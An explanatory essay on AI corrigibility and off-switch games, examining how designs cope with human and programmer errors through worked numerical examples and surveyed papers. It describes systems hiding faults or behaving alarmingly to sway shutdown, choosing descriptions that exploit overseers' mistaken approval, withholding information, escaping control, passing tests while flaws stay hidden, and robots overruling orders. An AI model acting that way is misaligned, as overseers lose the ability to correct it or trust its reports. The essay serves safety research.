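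### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that a draft reply is worth 10 if it is right for the patient and −20 if it is misleading, and that 80% of drafts are right. Sending one unseen is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A perfect nurse would raise this to 8 by stopping every misleading draft. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever kind of draft she is reading, asking her is worth

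$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20\,e \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 as long as $e$ is below one third, so a system with these figures will defer even to a rather careless nurse.

Now suppose the system is overconfident and estimates a 99% chance that a draft is right. It then values sending a draft unseen at 9.7 and asking at $9.9 - 10.1e$, so it stops asking once $e$ passes about 2%.

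| Nurse's error rate | True value of asking | Value of asking as the overconfident system estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Sending unseen | 4.0 | 9.7 |

If the nurse errs 5% of the time, the overconfident system sends every draft without showing it to her. The clinic gets 4 points per draft instead of 7.4, and one reply in five is misleading instead of one in a hundred. Making the system consult the nurse and then decide for itself wouldn't help much. After she rejected a draft, it would calculate an 84% chance that the draft was fine and send it anyway.

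Both thresholds follow from one rule. Asking gains the harm that the nurse stops and loses the good drafts that she rejects. For an action the system would otherwise take, it should ask if

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \;<\; \frac{\text{expected harm}}{\text{expected benefit}}$$

with both quantities taken from the system's own estimates. The correct estimates are 4 and 8, which makes the ratio one half. The overconfident system's are 0.2 and 9.9.

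The design can therefore forgive a mistaken objective. If the staff forgot to tell the system that two drugs are dangerous together, it may rate a deadly reply highly, but the nurse will usually catch it. The design is much less forgiving of a mistaken prior, the probability a system assigns before it sees any evidence. If the nurse errs 3% of the time, a system with a prior of 98% still asks her, but one with a prior of 99% doesn't, and its average loss is more than 3.6 points higher.

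Errors of judgement also matter more in some situations than in others. For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choices respond to the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The second term dominates when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has little idea of when to overrule it.

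Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

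Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that human error undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. In his example, an assistant called Rob is 90% sure that his employer Alice would like an expensive hotel. Rob thinks booking it is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected value of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once, so Rob stops asking if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident system won't ask. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write a correct reward function. If people sometimes err, designers have to write a good prior over people's preferences instead, which Neth expects to be equally hard.

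Neth grants that Rob is right not to ask if his prior is reasonable, since Rob expects that Alice would more often spoil a good plan than stop a bad one. But a system with a strange prior would reason the same way, and the change it is considering might be permanent. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, in which a plan stops climate change but also turns the sky orange.

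Neth also points out that the argument for asking rests on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which assumes that a system maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Systems that give extra weight to the worst case don't satisfy the first assumption, and they can rationally refuse free information because it might mislead them. Combining worst-case planning with deference may therefore weaken a system's incentive to ask.

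Questions also take up people's time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the main results of the original game hold only if asking carries no penalty. The overconfident system at the clinic expects to gain just 0.2 points from asking a perfect nurse, so it would stop asking even her if it subtracted 0.3 points per draft for her time.

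### The case for disobeying

The system described so far learns nothing from one decision to the next. A robot that receives many orders from the same person can work out what she generally wants, and then recognise some of her orders as mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that always obeys. In its example, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

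In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a person orders one of ten actions in each round. Her preferences are weights on the ten features of each action. She sometimes orders a worse action than she could have, but the worse an action is, the less likely she is to order it (a Boltzmann model of error). The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and then takes the action that looks best, whether or not she ordered it. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes full use of the evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes errs. In the long run, the robot gains more from disobeying a more erratic person, but it also takes longer to learn her preferences from her orders.

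The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a shop sells three jars of spread, priced at $2, $3 and $4, and price is the only feature in the robot's model. Whatever weight the robot gives to price, it ranks either the cheapest or the most expensive jar highest. Its owner orders the $3 jar because it is the only one without nuts. No preference the robot can represent would explain this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and brings her a different jar, however often she repeats the order.

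The simulations showed the same effect. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than they should have and could end up doing worse than a robot that just followed orders, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still outperformed the obedient robot. Including too many features seems safer than including too few, because extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of what a person says.

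One simple kind of robot adopts whichever weights make a person's orders most likely. A wrong assumption about how often she makes mistakes did not harm this robot. As with the commuter's train and bus, the error changes the strength of the inferred preferences but not their order. The theoretically optimal robot is less forgiving of this error because it also relies on a prior.

The simple robot can also test its own model. Judging from a single order, it should nearly always agree that the order was sensible, so Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders and count how often it agreed. If the count was low, the robot concluded that its model lacked something and went on obeying. This reduced the damage from missing features and barely worsened the performance of robots whose models were complete. The simulated people made only random slips, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge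 that real people's mistakes are not so simple. They recommend that designers favor obedience for now.

### A sign error

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate about whether this readiness to overrule people is a feature or a bug. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that it is a bug. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which case she is in. A safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the system calculate +54 instead of −50.

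The system is properly uncertain about which case it is in, and it can learn this from the person's orders. But even if she makes it clear that this is the bad case, the faulty formula gives the harmful action a value of 54, so the system takes it. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5 points. The other 95% of cases add at most 2 points each, or 1.9 on average, so people would be better off without the system. Giving it the option to shut down changes nothing, because a faulty system values shutting down at zero and the harmful action at 54.

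A shutdown command that the system is hard-coded to obey does help. The person orders the safe action, and switches the system off if it starts on the other one. She gets 1 point when the formula is right and none when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it expects to get by continuing, the system leaves the switch alone when avoiding it has a small disadvantage, but avoids it when doing so has a small benefit, such as putting the switch's hardware to another use.

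The self-test with ten orders can also fail. Carey imagines a system that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its model predicts her perfectly, and then performs the bad action forever.

A single wrong sign is a small mistake, measured by the attention needed to avoid it, so this design is brittle to programming slips. It forgives errors about the quantities it is uncertain about, but not errors in the formula it takes for granted. In principle, a system could be uncertain about the formula too. Carey replies that nobody can compute with every possible set of values and beliefs, so real systems will depend on shortcuts that could contain errors. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong.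 The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, a problem he leaves open.

Milli and colleagues show that a robot with a good model should sometimes disobey, while Carey's concern is the off switch people need when the model is bad. The two positions are compatible if designers separate ordinary orders from the shutdown command. A robot could question an order to fetch the wrong jar and still stop whenever its owner tells it to. This compromise carries little risk where stopping is harmless, but a car that stops in fast traffic because a toddler pressed the button is dangerous.

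### When the system knows things the person doesn't

Even a person who never reasons badly can decide badly if she lacks information. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether she has version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

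| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1 and says no. On version 2.0 she expects 2 and says yes, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any question is about new code, and the average rises to 1.75. Under this policy the assistant avoids her off switch half the time, even though she is rational and its goal is identical to hers.

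Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which the assistant should ask a better-informed user fewer questions. It has three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user knows only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. If she knows the full number, it should run one kind of code without asking. Her extra knowledge makes a new division of labour possible, and in this case the best one involves less asking.

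If the payoffs in the table are right, these policies give the user the best available results, and not asking does no harm. Garber and colleagues caution that such tables may not capture everything people care about. Suppose that running old code on version 2.0 destroys the user's backups, which is worth −20 rather than −1, and that she knows this but the assistant doesn't. Because the assistant no longer asks in this case, it runs the old code and the average payoff falls to −3. If it always asked, she would always say no, and the average would be zero.

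The best remedy is for the assistant to report what it knows. If it tells her which kind of code it has, she can make the right choice in all four cases, and the average is 2 even with the backups at risk. Garber and colleagues prove that a system that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. But a system that gains a few more messages, and still can't report everything, may defer less than before.

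### Language models that ask

Language models may not calculate whether a question is worth asking. Neth notes that nothing in their architecture clearly corresponds to the decision rules in these games, so we need experiments to find out when the models ask questions.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 sessions each of workplace tasks with important information missing, which the models could use a tool to ask the user for. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the model's actions for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By that point a system may already have sent the email that the question was about. The figures don't measure how much harm came from not asking, since a model can sometimes guess a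 missing detail or find it in a file. Newer models may also behave differently.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Without such prompting, models often settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous request and confidently gave a wrong answer. When told to ask more, they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests this is because developers train models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one.

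Li and colleagues train for both skills. They reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. A separate reward or penalty depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. This is close to rewarding the model for the value of information that makes deferring worthwhile in the off-switch game.

Such training can produce fairly good judgement. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and complete instructions together, so it must have misjudged at least 16% of the complete ones, presumably by asking unnecessarily. It is less clear how far such results carry over to other settings. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, and the same change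 to the software around a model made one model more successful and another less successful.

Most of this research concerns omissions, and it tends to assume a user who can reliably supply the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes details from reports of software faults and lets the agent question a simulated user who has the full specification. *LHAW* (2026) similarly gives its question-answering tool the original, complete instructions. In the terms of the worked example, the simulated users' error rate is close to zero. The experiments can reveal when a system is too confident to ask, but not what it should do when a user confidently gives a wrong answer.

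### Mistakes that nobody notices

If the clinic's nurse makes independent slips 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repeating the question doesn't correct a false belief. Horter mentions people who fail to notice that the milk has gone off. If a robot asks such a person whether to make pancakes with it, she will say yes every time. A robot that can smell the milk should tell her it has gone off, just as the assistant should tell the user about the code. If neither of them knows, asking for her approval won't prevent the mistake.

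People can also be wrong about themselves. Neth points out that Alice may say, and believe, that she wants the expensive hotel when she doesn't. A clearer question wouldn't fix this, and there may be no fact the system could show her, as there was in the milk example.

Fatigue is different because the questions themselves cause it. It may also push the errors in one direction, since it is quicker to approve a draft than to find the fault in it. Let $r$ be the share of good drafts that the nurse wrongly rejects and $f$ the share of misleading ones that she wrongly approves. Asking her is then worth

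$$8(1-r) - 4f$$

A nurse who approves everything without reading it has $r = 0$ and $f = 1$, so asking her is worth 4, the same as sending every draft unseen. The records would still show that a person had approved each reply. A system that learned from her approvals would also rate its drafts as excellent, making it more confident and less likely to ask.

Suppose she can read only 20 of each day's 100 drafts carefully, and approves the rest unread. If the 20 are chosen at random, the average value is 4.8. If the system picks out the 20 misleading drafts for her to read, the average is 8. Asking less often can therefore make oversight much more effective, but only if the system can identify where it is likely to be wrong, which an overconfident system can't do. *LHAW* measures the improvement per question, which seems a better target for developers than the number of questions.

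The hardest case is approval that the system has influenced. If a system can describe a bad plan in 20 ways, and a person has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each description, there is a 64% chance that they would approve at least one. The system can then pick the description most likely to win approval. The person's judgement is no worse than before, but the system has searched for their mistakes, much as a maximiser finds the overrated entries in a table. A robot that has learned to seek approval would have a reason to do this, while one that aimed at the person's true preferences would not.

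Garber and colleagues cite research by Leon Lang and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws if the people judging it see only part of what happened. In Garber and colleagues' own model, even a system that shares a person's goals can have an incentive to mislead her. If she ignores what she could infer from the system's asking, giving her more information can make the joint result worse, so the system might do better by keeping her less informed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a more familiar motive a system might have for withholding information, which is to keep people from rewriting its reward function.

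A system might also change what people want. Neth sets this possibility aside, but warns that Rob might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy, and that an off switch wouldn't prevent it. Her approval would then be sincere, and whether she had lost anything would depend on whether we judged by her old or new preferences.

A practice from contracts between people offers a partial remedy for some of these problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting an outside adjudicator with better information to fill them later. At the clinic, a second reviewer could look at the patient's records instead of the system's summary. She could still be tired or mistaken, but she wouldn't share the errors the summary caused.

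## Whether a nearly right system corrects the rest

A nurse who rejects a bad draft from the system corrects one decision but doesn't remove the fault that produced it, and the next version may have the same fault. Some researchers hope that a roughly right system will help people find its remaining faults, so early mistakes matter less with each new version. Others expect this to work only for faults that are easy to see.

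### What a corrigible system does

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

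A system that maximises a fixed objective has an incentive to resist repair, because a repaired system would no longer pursue that objective. Soares and colleagues study a small version of this problem by looking for an objective that makes a system shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The system should also build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands. Apart from these requirements, it should do its normal work.

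The obvious approach, giving the system a reward $c$ for shutting down once someone has pressed the button, can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The system could give up 1 point of work to hide its faults, which would lower that chance to 10%. If $c$ is 2, hiding the faults raises its expected score from 6 to 8.3. If $c$ is 20, the system instead benefits from giving up 1 point of work to behave alarmingly, which raises the chance to 90% and its expected score from 15 to 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might do harm on purpose to get its button pressed.

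With $c$ at exactly 10, the system gains nothing from either trick, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all their conditions. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive, and advised against simply adding penalties for deception, because the system would then search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition missed.

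### The basin of attraction

Two years later, Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that a nearly right system would help to correct itself, in a blog post also called *Corrigibility* (2017). He starts with a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, meaning what she would like it to do now, rather than on a long-term goal of its own. She wants the system to switch off when she presses the off button, so it does, without anyone having to balance rewards.

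Christiano's next premise is that rough knowledge of a person is enough for this. The system that drafts letters for a clinic could misjudge how much detail patients want and still predict that the clinic's manager doesn't want it to lie to her. Christiano thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a misleading plan. He also expects systems to get better at such predictions as they become more capable. He disputes Yudkowsky's earlier suggestion that these judgements only seem easy to humans.

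In this argument, most systems would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so any error in those preferences would persist. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about what she wants, but it can still know that she would rather it were right. If the clinic's system overvalues long replies, it will still show the manager the cases it is least sure about when it helps train its replacement. The replacement will learn from her answers, and the old system won't try to pass on its preference for long replies.

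If these premises hold, many different starting points lead to the same result. Together, these starting points are called a basin of attraction. Christiano compares successive versions of the system to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam. The system's builders would only have to get close enough for it to be corrigible.

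Whether a nearly right system corrects its remaining errors depends largely on why it accepts correction. Christiano thinks that if a system defers to a person only because doing so serves the long-term goals they share, a slight difference in goals would make them adversaries. He sees the same danger in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, if the system infers the person's values by a slightly wrong method.

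He also concedes that some small changes would take a system out of the basin, and that designers would have to choose a kind of system in which such changes are unlikely. A system's learned corrigibility, like anything else it has learned, may fail in situations unlike its training. He thought people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, though they couldn't know that it would.

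### When errors shrink and when they grow

A simple recurrence makes the disagreement easier to state. Let $e_n$ be the error that remains after $n$ rounds of correction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round multiplies it by $k$:

$$e_{n+1} = k\,e_n$$

With $k = 0.5$, an error of 0.2 falls to 0.025 after three rounds. With $k = 1.2$, it grows to about 0.35. In these terms, Christiano claims that $k$ stays below 1 for a corrigible system.

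However, $k$ probably depends on the size of the error, since a system with a worse picture of its overseer's wishes gives her worse help. Suppose $k = 0.5 + 2e$. Errors below 0.25 then shrink and errors above 0.25 grow. An error of 0.2 falls to about 0.13 after three rounds, while an error of 0.3 rises to about 0.48. The process is forgiving of errors well inside the basin, but near the edge a small difference changes the outcome: an error that starts at 0.24 shrinks toward zero, while one that starts at 0.26 keeps growing. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured $k$ for real systems.

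Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, argues that to stay inside the basin, a system must be willing to change its own objective for as long as that objective is wrong. It must judge such changes by some other standard, because replacing an objective always looks like a mistake when judged by that objective. The changes must also be guided by what people want, so the system has to care about that already. Each round of changes has to make net progress without taking the system out of the basin. Dearnaley regards this last requirement as a hard research project, so a system too weak to contribute to research wouldn't be much help.

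Dearnaley believes that any sufficiently capable system that starts close enough to human values would meet these requirements, because it could work out that it should. His argument depends on a definition of purpose in which living things get their purposes from evolution and built things get theirs from their builders. An AI system that grasped this would conclude that its purpose was what its builders intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake.

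This looks like the weakest step, because understanding where a goal came from doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, MIRI researcher Max Harms points out that people use birth control even though they know sexual desire evolved because it led to children. Dearnaley's argument would persuade a system that already wanted to serve its makers. He accepts that a system with no interest in what people want is outside the basin, so his argument is mostly about how a system already inside it could improve.

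### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms proposes building systems whose only goal is corrigibility. This would remove other goals, the main thing that pulls a system out of the basin. He considers corrigibility almost unique among goals in being useful to people without giving a system a reason to protect it from change. An almost corrigible system should therefore help its makers improve it. Harms disagrees with Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge by itself when people train a system to satisfy their immediate preferences. He thinks they have to aim for it.

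In the interview with Wiblin, Harms says that earlier designs failed because they had a second goal besides corrigibility. A system that has to improve the world and also accept shutdown can reason that the world would be worse off without it. Making corrigibility the only goal would remove that conflict. Training would probably still produce a system that pursued some proxy for corrigibility, but such a system might be willing to search its own code for what people would regard as flaws and report them. Harms thinks that a system this close to corrigible could be good enough, as long as it doesn't become more powerful than the people correcting it.

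Harms also describes a hypothetical system that is nearly right but might not correct the rest. It is 99% corrigible and cares 1% about making paper clips. It could escape from its makers and satisfy the 1% at the expense of the 99%. When asked which part would win, Harms replies that nobody knows.

Whether the system escapes depends on how much it can gain or lose on each goal, as well as on the percentages. Suppose it adds up its two goals, weighting corrigibility at 99% and paper clips at 1%, and that escaping loses 1 point of corrigibility. If paper clips can add at most 1 point, escaping loses 0.99 and gains 0.01, so the system stays. If a universe of paper clips adds 1,000 points, escaping still loses 0.99 but gains 10, so the system leaves. A small foreign goal can therefore be harmless or decisive, depending on whether its value has a limit.

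Harms calls his own proposal extremely dangerous and would prefer the world to stop building more capable systems. He says it is worth investigating how close is close enough. According to the interview's introduction, nobody had yet tested his proposal with benchmarks or training runs.

### When testing stops finding errors

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, argues that the process stops too early. Its author, whom the replies call Jeremy, compares the process to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders soon find and fix the leaks. But the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and tests on the lake can't show whether this one will. The builders need a theory of waves, salt and rust to calculate how strong each part has to be.

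Some faults in an AI system might stay hidden until it has helped to run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Jeremy gives examples from human psychology. Someone may have a desire that she never thinks about because she has no way to fulfil it. She may behave well out of habit and drop the habit once she examines it. Or she may behave as though an imaginary mentor were watching, until she knows more than the mentor does.

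The recurrence can represent this if we split the error into two parts. Suppose tests reveal three-quarters of the initial error, and each round halves that part. The tests miss the remaining quarter, which grows by 20% per round as the system becomes more capable.

| Rounds | Error that tests reveal | Error that tests miss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.135 |
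| 3 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.124 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.216 |

The system improves for three rounds. After eight, it is worse than it was at the start, even though the tests detect almost no problems.

Repairs can also hide errors instead of removing them. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the system on examples of it, but this may only teach the system to pass the tests. Jeremy doesn't expect slower, continuous testing to solve this, because a system that can detect that it is being tested can easily behave well. He also thinks reading a system's written reasoning will help less than people hope, since many of these faults don't appear there until circumstances change. He concludes that the process is almost certain to fail with current methods, and that developers should pause until they have systems whose beliefs and desires they can inspect.

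Jeremy describes a system that at first can only guess at its future faults, and later is already acting on them. The best objection in the replies came from a commenter who asked why there couldn't be a period in between, when the system notices a fault starting to appear and still wants to report it. Jeremy agreed that there could be, but he expected many changes to be too quick for this, because a person who realises that she doesn't endorse a habit usually realises it all at once.

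The commenter answered that people often take years to change such habits, and that believers tend to lose their faith in stages. Jeremy accepted the comparison with religion, in which the developers resemble a pastor who notices the first doubts. He maintained that a system with many ways to improve itself would change faster than a person. Whether $k$ stays below 1 may depend on how long the period lasts, and neither side has evidence from AI systems about its length.

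Another commenter wondered whether the argument assumed that the system had no corrigible motive to begin with. Jeremy replied that this was closer to his conclusion than to an assumption. Many different sets of motives would pass the same tests, so he thinks training is unlikely to happen on one without serious flaws. A third commenter, who had previously defended something like the basin, agreed that there wasn't much of one, but still thought that fairly small changes to current training methods might be enough.

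### Mistakes in the definition

Correction is harder when the mistake concerns what counts as a correction. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, assuming they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It accepts corrections to its beliefs about what satisfies people, but not to its goal of maximising satisfaction. The programmer's sign error in the shutdown example had the same effect.

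A commenter on another post gives a more extreme example, in which a system takes corrigibility to mean doing what people say. It fully meets this definition by installing a device in everyone that makes them say paper clips matter most, and by keeping a small population alive so that it can go on obeying them.

Dearnaley and Jeremy argued about such cases in the replies to Jeremy's post. Jeremy claimed that a system that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Dearnaley answered that a system that weighs evidence properly can always change its mind, however confident it is. Suppose the clinic's system gives odds of a million to one that patients like long replies. If the manager's corrections are right 90% of the time and her errors are independent, each correction divides those odds by nine, so the system will agree with her after seven corrections.

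This works only if the system gives her view some chance of being right. If it treats satisfaction as the goal by definition, the odds against her view are infinite, and seven million corrections won't change them. Dearnaley replies that a good reasoner who meets a one-in-a-billion surprise will look for explanations it hadn't considered. He says a system that couldn't do this would reason worse than people do, so people could hopefully outwit it. That may be true for beliefs about the world, but it is less clear for a goal, because evidence that people dislike being drugged doesn't conflict with an instruction to maximise a faulty measure of their satisfaction.

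Dearnaley accepts that even his ideal system would stop deferring to someone whose corrections seemed confused, and he thinks it is impossible to build a rational system that would always defer. Jeremy wants a system to remain correctable even when its designers have made mistakes. The difference matters most when the system itself is confused, as with the robot that kept bringing its owner the wrong jar because its model could not represent her nut allergy.

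### Mistakes the overseer endorses

The argument so far has assumed that the overseer is right and the system is wrong. Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseer may have a distorted idea of her own values. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, or prefer advisers who agree with her. She may also make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as when choosing which changes to make to her own mind. A corrigible system brings its behaviour closer to what she endorses, so it won't remove these errors and may help her act on them.

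Suppose what the overseer endorses differs from her true preferences by 0.1. With $k = 0.5$, the system's error relative to what she endorses soon approaches zero, but its error relative to her true preferences can remain at about 0.1 forever. For that error to shrink further, she would have to correct herself as well. This would require a basin of attraction around human values, in which people who start with somewhat mistaken values gradually reach better ones.

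Dai then argues that Christiano's case for corrigibility has a problem whether or not such a basin exists. If it doesn't, a corrigible system isn't safe. If it does, a system that tries to learn human values directly might also reach them from an imperfect start, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage. Dai doesn't claim to know whether the basin exists and suggests that researchers pay more attention to the alternatives.

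One reply suggested that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that people would stay inside it if they were careful. Someone with good habits of reasoning can use them to find mistakes in particular values, and can notice which habits work. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated, generously by his own account, that the equivalent of three people were working full time on how to reason about such questions in connection with AI.

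Another commenter thought that corrigibility at least guards against lock-in, where a mistake becomes permanent, because people can always change their minds later. Dai answered that an overseer who avoids arguments against her beliefs could lock in her mistakes just as firmly. If a system had learned her values explicitly, others could examine them and notice that she avoids such arguments.

Corrections may also lead to more than one stable state. People shape the system through their corrections, and the system shapes the society the next generation grows up in. A commenter described how a series of steps, each seemingly reasonable to the people alive at the time, could lead to a world where everyone lies in the sun with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. This state would be stable because nobody in it would ask for a correction. The commenter proposed checking whether people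 could still survive in the wild, which would catch this case but few subtler ones.

### Rules for actions tolerate more error

Even if correction is slow or incomplete, the remaining errors may do little harm. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that a slightly wrong long-term goal, optimised extremely hard, leads to a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely and reject options such as resisting shutdown or taking power. He expects this aim to tolerate much more error. Unlike Christiano, he is arguing that a system can withstand mistakes, not that it can recover from them.

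Carlsmith's reason is that the important motives apply to actions, not to long-term results. A system with a rule against lying refuses any action that involves a lie. It would refuse even if it expected that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

Suppose training gives one system our concept of honesty and another a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training and differ in some strange cases. If honesty keeps the first system from taking power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, since the cases where the concepts differ need not be the dangerous ones. Honest people also disagree about unusual examples, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will deceive us when it matters.

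Carlsmith thinks rejecting dangerous actions is more like recognising a cat than searching for the most catlike picture, because the system uses the concept as a filter and doesn't try to push it to an extreme.

The comparison holds only while nothing else in the system is searching for gaps in the filter. A strong long-term goal would give the system a reason to search, and even a rare gap could then do as much damage as the clinic's rare overrated drafts. Carlsmith thinks this may be the central difficulty. He expects people to want some systems to pursue long-term results, and hopes to limit the danger by also restricting what those systems can do.

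He lists other difficulties. If a rule has too little weight, the system will break it when doing so advances a goal enough, while too much weight can make the system obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of breaking it. The system's concept of lying may no longer fit the world once the system starts to think about the world in new terms. None of this helps if the system is only pretending to follow instructions.

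Carlsmith observes that people have argued that value is fragile, but not that corrigibility is. To argue that corrigibility is fragile, they would have to show that a slightly different rule, which produces the same behaviour in training, would probably lead a capable system to seek power. Jeremy's point that many sets of motives pass the same tests shows that the rule could be different, but not that the difference would be catastrophic. However, Carlsmith relies mainly on how well current systems cope with unfamiliar inputs, and he acknowledges that systems with real opportunities to take power may behave differently.

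### Mistakes that act before anyone can correct them

Engineers who build a bad aeroplane can study the wreckage and build a better one. Harms argues in the interview with Wiblin that a mistake with a superintelligent system might leave nobody to do that. The speed of correction then matters, as well as whether the error shrinks. If $k$ is below 1, the errors in all rounds add up to

$$\frac{e_0}{1-k}$$

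which for an initial error of 0.2 is 0.4 if $k = 0.5$, and 2 if $k = 0.9$. Suppose that the chance of an irreversible disaster in each round is a tenth of the current error. The overall chance is then about 4% in the first case and 18% in the second, even though the error eventually disappears in both.

Developers could also reduce the damage a given error can do. Harms proposes keeping the system from becoming more powerful than its overseers while they are correcting it. Carlsmith suggests raising a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, and testing it thoroughly at the new level before giving it more important work. If this cut the risk from a tenth of the error to a hundredth, the 18% would fall to about 2%. With $k$ above 1, the same precautions would only delay a disaster, because the error and the risk would keep growing.

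## Comparing designs on the same mistakes

Developers can add testing and limits on power to almost any design, but they still have to choose the design. Published results are hard to compare for this purpose, because each paper picks its own mistakes and its own measure of harm. A fairer comparison gives every design the same mistakes:

1. Write down the available options and what each is worth by the true preferences.
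2. List the mistakes to test, with their likely sizes and, if possible, their probabilities.
3. Work out the average true value of what each design does with correct input, and then with each mistake.
4. Report all the results, including those for correct input.

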